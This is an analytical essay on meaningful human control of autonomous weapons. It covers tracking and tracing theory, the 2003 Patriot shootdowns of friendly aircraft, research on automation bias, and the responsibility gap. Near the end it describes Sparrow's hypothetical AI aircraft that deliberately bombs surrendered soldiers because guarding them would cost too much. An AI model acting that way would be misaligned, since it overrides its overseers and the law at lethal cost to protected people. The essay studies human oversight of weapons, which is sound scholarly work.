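But planners have to define in advance where one attack ends, by area, time or number of strikes. Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack begins at activation, because from then on everything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS did not list reauthorisation among its measures, but it did include a limit on the number of engagements that a weapon can "undertake autonomously", which has a similar effect once the weapon reaches that limit.

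Reauthorisation fails if approval becomes a habit. Boulanin and colleagues say that a system that waits for a person's approval may in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if that person merely rubber-stamps its calculations. Reauthorisation also fails if the commander lacks current information. Asking her every ten minutes achieves little if her only picture of the valley is an hour old.

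Deactivation stops a weapon that has malfunctioned or whose situation has changed. Engineers have to build in a way to stop the weapon, planners decide when it should stop by itself, and a supervisor can stop it during the attack. The supervisor needs a communication link, and her decision can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to take effect. If the delay is one minute and the munition takes 20 seconds to dive on a target, an order given after the dive begins will arrive too late. An enemy may also jam the link.

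For that reason, designers add fail-safes, which make the weapon return, shut down or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. The December draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a fail-safe. A munition with only a six-hour timer could arguably satisfy that wording, even though nobody could stop it before the timer ran out. Armies have a reason to avoid very sensitive fail-safes, because an enemy can easily defeat a munition that aborts its mission whenever it loses contact.

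Someone must also watch the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people that robots need: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Three munitions with one payload each would therefore need seven people. An army that bought autonomous weapons to reduce staffing may not want to provide that many.

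These limits do little if the weapon can change them. If a person must approve any change to the mission parameters, the weapon cannot on its own enlarge its area, extend its time or widen its target profile based on data recorded since launch. Designers can enforce this most firmly by stopping the software from learning once the weapon is in service. Otherwise, a person has to examine each change during the operation. The ICRC warns that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user can no longer predict its effects.

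This measure can fail gradually, because the December draft covered only changes that "significantly" modify the mission parameters. Many small changes could add up to a large one that nobody approved. The measure can also fail if the operator does not understand the request. For example, an operator asked to approve lowering the system's matching threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 may not know which additional vehicles the system would attack.

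### When only seconds remain

Air defence is the hardest case for these measures because it leaves almost no time after launch. A ship under attack by 20 missiles cannot limit itself to one engagement, and its crew would lose vital seconds if it had to reauthorise every shot. Yet Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire without a person approving each target, and found that decades of use had raised no significant questions about their legality. They say people control these systems through the same steps as with Patriot, from the rules of engagement to live supervision.

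People therefore have to make their judgement about individual targets before they activate the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that if events move too fast for human supervision, people must compensate with stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Such limits suit air defence unusually well because an incoming missile is military by nature, has nobody on board, and moves in a way that few civilian objects do. Armed forces can also warn civilian aircraft and ships by radio to stay out of the area while the system is active.

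Even a target profile with a low error rate can lead to too many attacks on friendly aircraft when the sky is crowded and nearly every aircraft is friendly. Suppose that all of the roughly 41,000 friendly flights in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had passed a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and that the software had misidentified one in 10,000 (again an invented figure). The batteries would have attacked about four friendly aircraft.

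So before an officer switches a battery to automatic mode, she has to find out what else will be flying, whether any of it could match the profile, and how long her information will stay valid. On a warship in an empty stretch of sea, with an exclusion zone in force for the next hour, she can probably answer these questions well. Next to a working airport, she would need a profile that reliably excludes airliners and a crew that returns the battery to semi-automatic mode as soon as the traffic changes. If she has neither, she should leave it in semi-automatic mode, even though some missiles may get through.

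## How do philosophers and engineers define control without constant supervision?

Most people would say that an officer who has checked what else will be flying still controls a Patriot battery in automatic mode, even though she neither picks the targets nor approves the shots. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, gave an explanation for this that much of the later research builds on. They took it from an older debate about when people are responsible for their own actions.

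### Guidance control

In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has ordinary causes, provided that the right kind of process led to the action. They called this form of control *guidance control*, and it requires the process to meet two conditions.

A person has guidance control over an action only if the decision-making process behind it responds at least moderately to reasons. This means that, in a fairly wide range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone with agoraphobia who sees that a person in the street needs help. He knows he should go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors, so he lacks guidance control over staying in.

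The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may blame or praise her for them. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition even if he acts sensibly. Someone who tosses a coin to decide an important matter meets it, because she chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

The coin is already a device outside the person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act. They then apply both conditions to the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, and call the adapted versions *tracking* and *tracing*.

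### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if the facts had been different. One image classifier correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in new pictures, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves. It was not tracking the animals, because it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

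A weapon has to track both facts and reasons. It would detect children at the target if there were any, and would not report any if there were none. It would also hold fire if their presence gave people a reason to call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect tracking by software that works with probabilities, and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

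Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink.

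Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition with no radio link to search farmland. She wants to destroy tanks and spare tractors.

| Conditions met | The munition | The people |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Distinguishes tanks from tractors by their actual features, on any ground and in any light it is likely to meet | The commander knows its limits and knows that she will answer for what it hits |
| Tracking only | The same | The programmers know its limits but consider its use the commander's business; she accepts responsibility but thinks it cannot make mistakes |
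| Tracing only | Attacks any large vehicle standing on mud, because the tanks in its training pictures stood on mud | The engineers have told the commander about the flaw; she knows she will answer for it and launches anyway, hoping that the tractors stay on the road |
| Neither | The same flaw | Nobody has found the flaw, and the programmers and the commander each rely on the other |

Nobody watches the munition in any of these versions, yet in the first it still counts as under human control. In the second, the munition may do nothing wrong that day, but nobody is in a position to notice when its limits start to matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing, besides identifying someone to blame afterwards, ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm. In the third, the commander deserves blame for gambling, but she does not control which vehicles the munition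 hits. A tractor on mud gives her a reason to hold fire, and the munition does not respond to it.

The account also explains the problem in Horowitz and Scharre's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. He would press it whether or not children were standing beside the target, so his presence does not make the system more responsive to reasons. If he does not know what turns on the light, he cannot satisfy the tracing condition either. The system might still meet both conditions if the light responds to the right reasons and somebody else understands how it works, but then the army could remove him without losing any human control.

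Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. He argues that declaring the safety driver responsible would not be enough to achieve tracing. The driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it practically possible to act on that responsibility.

Other scholars had disagreed about whether control requires someone to decide shortly before each attack. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro thought that it did. Mark Roorda thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures could be enough, because commanders who followed them would use autonomous weapons only where the weapons would behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that current procedures ensure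 it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require her to consider these questions even if she is unable to do so.

They also thought that the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on an unpredictable battlefield, so a weapon that started attacks there without supervision would be outside human control. But engineers can improve tracking without improving the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. The same reasoning supports exclusion zones around air-defence systems.

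### Whose reasons should the system follow?

Under the 2018 definition, the reasons must be human, but they may belong to a designer, a legislator or someone else along the chain instead of the operator. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) considered whose reasons matter in cars that people and software take turns driving. They placed reasons on a scale by how closely those reasons influence what the system does. A driver's intention to steer is very close to the action, the decision to overtake is further away, and the plan to go home is further still. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) adds moral reasons, such as respect for traffic regulations.

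Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski quotes this rule. In their example, a driver asks to take the wheel, and the car lets her. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction, and she is not slowing down. Safety is a more distal reason than her wish to drive, so the car takes back control.

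This is the right result, but it depends on where safety is on the scale. Lucy's plan to be home by seven is also more distal than her intention to brake for a pedestrian, so the rule makes the car brake only if safety is more distal than that plan. Whoever orders the scale therefore makes the moral decision in advance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that the choice of which reasons a particular system should track "remains a normative question on which reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree".

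A commander's intention to hit a particular tank would be a proximal reason, her plan to stop an armoured advance a more distal one, and the law on attacks still more distal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, warns that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. A munition would fail in this way if it hit the type of tank its commander had specified, but did so an hour after a ceasefire began.

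Kozlovski raises the harder problem that reasons sometimes do not settle a choice, even when everyone agrees on what the reasons are. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski's own example is an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. A program could give each consideration a numerical weight and calculate an answer, but the weights would require a unit of measurement that may not exist.

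The rule on proportionality has the same difficulty, since there is no common unit for civilian lives and military advantage. Kozlovski suggests that a system might detect such cases and pass them to a person, use an explicit method to settle them, or rest on a form of control not centred on reasons. A munition without a radio link cannot refer cases to a person, but its commander could settle the matter in advance by ruling out any attack with civilians nearby. She would then give up some attacks that the law allows.

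### Four properties that engineers can design for

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues translated tracking and tracing into four properties of a system. They worked through two examples: a self-driving car with a supervising driver, and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The system needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which their software can operate. Designers should also specify where it ought to operate, and they may conclude that it should not operate in some settings.

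People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a driver thinks the car is steering while its software relies on the driver to steer, nobody is steering. An employer using the interview software needs it to measure what the employer means by teamwork.

A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

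responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver may have final authority over the car but be unable to use it, because she has stopped paying attention or because the car warns her only at the last second. Similarly, the Patriot crews in 2003 had an override but lacked the training to judge when to use it.

The fourth property is a link in both directions between human decisions and the system's actions. People should know that they are responsible for morally significant decisions when they make them. Investigators should later be able to find out which decisions led to a given result, which requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which did not require records.

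They consider each property necessary but do not claim that all four together are sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and they set no threshold. An engineer can therefore use their list to choose the better of two designs, but a regulator cannot use it to judge whether either is good enough.

### Measuring control in automated driving

According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, researchers have possibly applied these ideas more to driving than to any other field outside weapons. Much of the work has been conceptual, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* ended by proposing further research, including empirical studies.

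George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) carried out such a study with 24 drivers in a simulator, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they controlled only the steering. In one mode, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the software gave way whenever the driver turned the wheel with more than slight force, and began to take over again about a second after the driver let go. In every automated trial, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

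Each person drove four trials in each mode. After each one, they rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with statements based on the properties above, for example that they had sufficient control, felt responsible and felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers felt less understood the more they and the software had worked against each other at the wheel. In their comments, drivers said they felt less in control when the car resisted them or seemed to want something else, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they intended.

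This result could be useful to engineers, because a car can record forces on the steering wheel continuously, but drivers cannot keep filling in questionnaires. The evidence is still limited. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community of one university, and George and colleagues regard the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The researchers had also warned participants that the software might fail, and it failed in every automated trial, whereas an ordinary driver may go months without seeing a failure. The ratings also measure only how much control people feel they have, and a driver can feel in control of a car that she could not stop in time.

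### Can anyone verify tracking in a learned system?

*CARE-Drive* (2026) describes a way to test the system instead of the driver's impressions. It covers vision-language models, which process both images and text and which researchers have begun to use for driving decisions. In earlier work on systems built from separate modules, researchers could write the relevant people and their reasons into the decision process. With CARE-Drive, testers state human reasons explicitly and examine only the model's behaviour, to see whether its decisions respond systematically to those reasons.

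This is close to what Nozick's idea requires, since testers can change a reason and see whether the decision changes with it. But they can only test situations they think of. The software that looked for snow would pass any test that did not include a husky in the snow.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, takes a strict view of "demonstrably and verifiably", holding that tracking does not hold if nobody can establish that the system is responsive. On that view, a weapon whose software nobody can examine well enough is outside human control even if it would behave perfectly. This seems right for weapons, because a commander cannot rely on responsiveness that nobody has been able to check. Somebody must still decide how much testing is enough, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for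 their "reasonable threshold".

### Does the definition allow too much?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what she is doing. The attack is a deliberate crime, and the commander is fully culpable. They argue that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that people can have control over a system and still use it unethically.

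That answer is reasonable if the purpose is to ensure that somebody is responsible. But for the munition that attacks vehicles on mud, it has the awkward consequence that an indifferent commander would have more control than a reluctant one, with the same weapon and the same victims. The commander in the table failed the tracking condition because she wanted to spare the tractors. If she had not cared about them, the munition would have tracked her reasons and counted as being under meaningful human control.

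Kozlovski discusses a proposal by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that would avoid this. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track *normative* reasons, which really count for or against an action, rather than *motivating* reasons, which people happen to act on. The danger to a farmer is a normative reason not to attack his tractor whether or not the commander cares, so the munition would fail in both cases. Kozlovski objects that people sometimes want systems to follow bad reasons. If a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is not clear that the car should refuse.

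Normative reasons also make it harder to say who controls a system. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* explains the objection that if a fact is a reason for one person, it is equally a reason for another, so a system's response to it does not identify who is responsible. Tracing can at least partly answer this objection because it requires a particular person who understands the system and their own role.

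The proposal also has a problem when applied to weapons. If tracking requires a system to respond to normative reasons, a massacre that goes exactly as its commander planned would not be under meaningful human control, which is a strange way to describe a deliberate crime. States deciding which weapons to permit might still prefer this version, because they can test how a munition responds to tractors but cannot know what its future users will care about.

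## Do people keep control in practice?

Most accounts of control rely on someone near the weapon who understands it well enough to doubt it. The evidence on whether real operators manage this comes from combat accidents, simulations and surveys. Only the accidents show what crews did with a real weapon.

### A minute to decide

The best-documented accident is the loss of the British Tornado, the first of the two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

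Early on 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classifies objects by how they fly and whether they answer a coded radio query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A descending aircraft that gave no answer fitted its profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The icons on a Patriot screen show the computers' conclusions, as MIT Technology Review explains, so the crew could see from the symbol how the object had been classified but not why.

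The IFF query brought no reply, and the battery fired. Both airmen died instantly. The crew had had about a minute to decide.

The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power loss that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The missing reply probably looked like confirmation, but it added very little, because the software already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. Operators barely test a machine's conclusion when they check it against evidence the machine has already used.

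It is not entirely clear whether a person or the software launched the missile. According to the British summary, the crew launched it. Hawley implies that the batteries were in automatic mode, since commanders afterwards put the launchers on standby so that the batteries could stay in that mode. The crew was in the loop on the first account and on the loop on the second, but in both cases it had the same symbol to go by and the same minute to act.

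The inquiry found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, and it identified eight contributory factors. The table lists six of the problems behind these factors, who could have acted on each one earlier, and what was left for the crew to do.

| What went wrong | Who could have acted earlier | What the crew could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have | Those who set the criteria | Nothing |
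| Training stressed speed and generic threats, and neglected false alarms | The US Army | Wait, against its training |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Those who deployed the battery without it | Use a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF | The battery and its headquarters | Probably nothing within a minute |
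| The Tornado's IFF failed without warning its crew | British engineers | Nothing |
| The return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were | Airspace planners | Nothing |

The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But Patriot crews had learned to engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them while they waited. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to a book that Bode and Watts cite. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

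### The F-18 and the F-16

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F-18 after a battalion officer ordered launchers brought to ready. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of them. According to the published summary, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary did not explain the mistake, NBC News reported in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

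According to Hawley, the batteries were firing at a false track, so they never misidentified the jet. He doubts that the crew knew what it had hit. If soldiers broke the rules, the Army needed better discipline, but if Hawley is right, it needed a system in which "ready" did not mean "fire". Both accounts could be true, since the public summary gave no detail about the violations.

On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site, chose it as his target and fired on it himself. People also misidentify their own side without an automatic mode, so the Patriot accidents alone cannot show that more automation leads to more mistakes.

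Patriot's error rate in that war depends on whether mistakes are counted per engagement or per observation of a friendly aircraft. Patriot took part in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The Defense Science Board noted that some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would mean the system wrongly fired perhaps once per million observations. An army deciding whether to buy Patriot might look at the second rate, but a lieutenant responding to an alarm needs the first to judge how likely the alarm is to be false, and her training gave her no reason to expect that rate to be so high.

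### Why watching is difficult

After the war, the Army's air-defence commander asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, whose laboratory investigated, thinks no crew can reliably do this. People are poor at watching a machine that is almost always right. They have little to do, so they lose track of the situation, and when something goes wrong they need time to understand it before they can decide anything. Over months they also lose the skill of doing the job by hand.

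Better simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which operators need to intervene are the hardest to reproduce in training. Patriot's design made the problem worse because its automatic mode offered few points at which operators could influence an engagement, other than by stopping it.

The Army added a layer of oversight to engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. It also included incidents like those of 2003 in the training and taught operators how to question a classification. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same sort of incident still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. These tests are probably the closest measure of the reforms, but he gives no figures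 from them.

### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts wanted to know whether Patriot was typical. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, using manufacturers' marketing, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. Where they could find the data, they recorded how quickly each system can fire after detecting a target in automatic mode, and how many targets it can track and engage at once. They treat both as rough indicators of how much room is left for human control. Several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds to fire. The Russian S-400 needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts then examined four systems that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft.

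Bode and Watts conclude that human control over particular attacks has become "meaningless", and that no government decided this should happen. Successive software upgrades gradually gave the machine more to do, until operators had a role that was minimal but impossibly complex. Because armies kept using the systems, this reduced role came to seem normal, and Bode and Watts argue that it now undercuts the standard states are discussing in Geneva.

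Patriot's history supports the first part of this argument. The logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. In its guidance, the Army at first told units not to use that mode. In 1991, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly too fast for crews to engage manually, and by 2003 they relied on it. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody defined the phrase, and Hawley saw little effect of the law on how the Army designed or used its systems.

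Some people outside the armed forces also appear to have accepted the reduced role. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they attack munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and a person can override them.

Other parts of the study are weaker. Response time measures what a machine can do, but its crew may seldom use the automatic mode. This is hard to check because, as Bode and Watts acknowledge, the rules of engagement are largely secret. An officer who knows that the sea around her ship is empty may still control a gun that reacts in six seconds. Bode and Watts would disagree because they regard the moment of use as decisive, which means that part of their finding follows from their definition of control.

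Bode and Watts also chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong, which can show how control fails but not how often. The failures also differed in kind. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner. The crew had been told that cruise missiles were coming, could not reach its superiors for authorisation, and had about ten seconds to decide. Nobody has established which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, a person misidentified the airliner. They reply that talk of human error distracts from the way the technology forces people into snap decisions. That is fair, but the ten-second limit came from the radar's range and would also have affected the crew of a fully manual weapon.

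The claim about a norm is the hardest to test. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. A military that had quietly accepted meaningless control would have had no reason to do that. Bode and Watts treat such measures as tactical changes that did not change the trend towards automation, and they seem to be right. Their evidence of a gradual drift is good, but it is less clear that governments now consider the result appropriate.

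### Trusting too much and too little

Before 2003, psychologists already called the crews' problem *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compares people who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight task with people who had none. It reports that those without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission, although it had no reliable instrument to contradict the software.

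A simulation like this can show cause and effect because the experimenters decide who gets the aid and when it fails, but it cannot show how a trained crew behaves when it believes a missile is coming.

Better software can make the bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more such errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for any army that wants both accurate software and alert operators.

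The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A little arithmetic shows how the two tendencies interact. Let *e* be the share of the software's yes-or-no conclusions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct conclusions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The share of wrong decisions is then

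*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

and the reviewer improves on the software alone only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*. Automation bias lowers *c*, and algorithm aversion raises *o*.

In an invented example, the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the correct conclusions. Her review reduces wrong decisions from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. If the software improves until it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but the reviewer grows complacent and catches only a fifth of the errors while still overruling 2 per cent of the correct conclusions, her review raises wrong decisions from 1 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. To reduce them, she would have to overrule fewer than about one in 500 correct conclusions. The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although firing at an airliner and letting a missile through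 have different victims. But it shows that adding a person does not automatically make a good system safer. Before an army can claim that it does, it needs to know both the share of errors its reviewers catch (*c*) and the share of correct conclusions they overrule (*o*).

### Nine countries and one academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both tendencies in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative, except that those in China and Russia covered only urban adults. Participants had to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had.

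People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off at the highest levels of knowledge. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also made a difference. The researchers could assign the description of the adviser but not people's knowledge of AI, so other characteristics of the people who know more may explain part of the pattern.

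Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by running the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed the survey, in return for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were most like them in age and education.

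The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, since cadets become second lieutenants, the rank of the officer in the Tornado case. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and the academy's teaching on AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

Some of the cadets' advantage may come from the later date of their study and not from the academy. Members of the public had answered by June 2023, when Horowitz and Kahn released their results. The cadets answered about two years later, after chatbots had become widely familiar, and the first study found that knowledge of AI changes how far people rely on it. The comparison is also uncertain because the public sample came from nine countries and the cadets came from one country's officer school.

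The two surveys provide little evidence of how a crew would act on duty in the middle of the night. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and wrong answers had no consequences. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the crew in the Tornado incident saw the software's answer first.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they required oversight that, on the available evidence, people cannot provide. He argues that this requirement is both ineffective and harmful, because it creates false confidence that a flawed system is safe and so allows agencies to adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. In his view, it also lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the people assigned to oversee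 the system.

Green was writing about civilian government, but his description closely fits the American requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, officials thought they could meet this requirement merely by having a person present. Without it, they might have had to show that the automatic mode was safe.

Green does not argue for removing people from the process. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. An army could hardly publish all of this, but it could give the evidence to a parliamentary committee.

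The evidence on remedies suggests that his argument goes too far if it means that nobody can ever review a machine's output well. The clearest example is interface design. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to improve meals with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some designs made people answer before they saw the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than attaching an explanation to the advice did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. The delay would also use up some of an air-defence crew's minute.

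According to the inquiry, more time would probably have saved the Tornado. That is a judgement about one case, and there may be no extra time against a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board wanted new displays, software and training to support greater operator control, but it did not measure their effect. The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets did well in a survey, but Patriot crews still had trouble in realistic tests after the Army had changed its courses. Both findings can be true if people can learn to be sceptical in general but still not recognise which alarm to doubt.

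A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. Patriot crews formally had it, but they were taught a doctrine of firing early, and a lieutenant who wrongly held back could have lost her battery. Giving the Air Force the decision to fire took it away from people who believed they were under attack. Nobody can say how well that worked in 2003, because Patriot did not fire again in that war and no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley objects that crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

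### What nobody has published

Very little of this evidence concerns autonomous weapons as armies use them now. Kahn and colleagues' research is mainly about decision-support systems, such as those used in Gaza and Iran. The most detailed public evidence on a weapon that can fire by itself is more than 20 years old, and much of the underlying material is still secret, including the Defense Science Board's full report.

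What the public knows about these incidents depends on who died. The Patriot inquiries took place because the victims were allied airmen, and the other cases that Bode and Watts studied involved airliners full of civilians. If an automatic system destroys the wrong truck in a war zone, perhaps nobody will examine the wreckage and no allied government will ask for a report. Accident reports also leave out the crews who doubt an alarm and rightly hold fire, so they cannot show how often operators catch errors. Armies could work out that rate, and how often operators wrongly hold fire, from the logs of their exercises and operational tests.

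## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Even if an army keeps full logs and investigates every mistaken strike, it may find nobody who deserves punishment. Suppose a commander orders an operator to send a loitering munition over farmland to look for army lorries. The munition has done well in tests, both of them know how it works, and their latest information shows no civilian traffic. Then an ambulance drives into the area with mud over its red crosses. The software misidentifies it as an army lorry, and the munition kills the driver and two patients. IHL protects ambulances, but nobody intended to hit one.

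### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, using mostly civilian examples. An operator learns from a machine's instructions what it will do, and she accepts responsibility for the result when she uses it accordingly. She is at fault if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. Machines that keep learning after delivery undermine this division of responsibility. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower may strand an executive on the 34th floor because of something it has learned in use. The operator did not command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Engineers cannot remove all such errors in advance, because the machine learns by making them.

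Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
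2. Some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control.
3. A machine cannot itself be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
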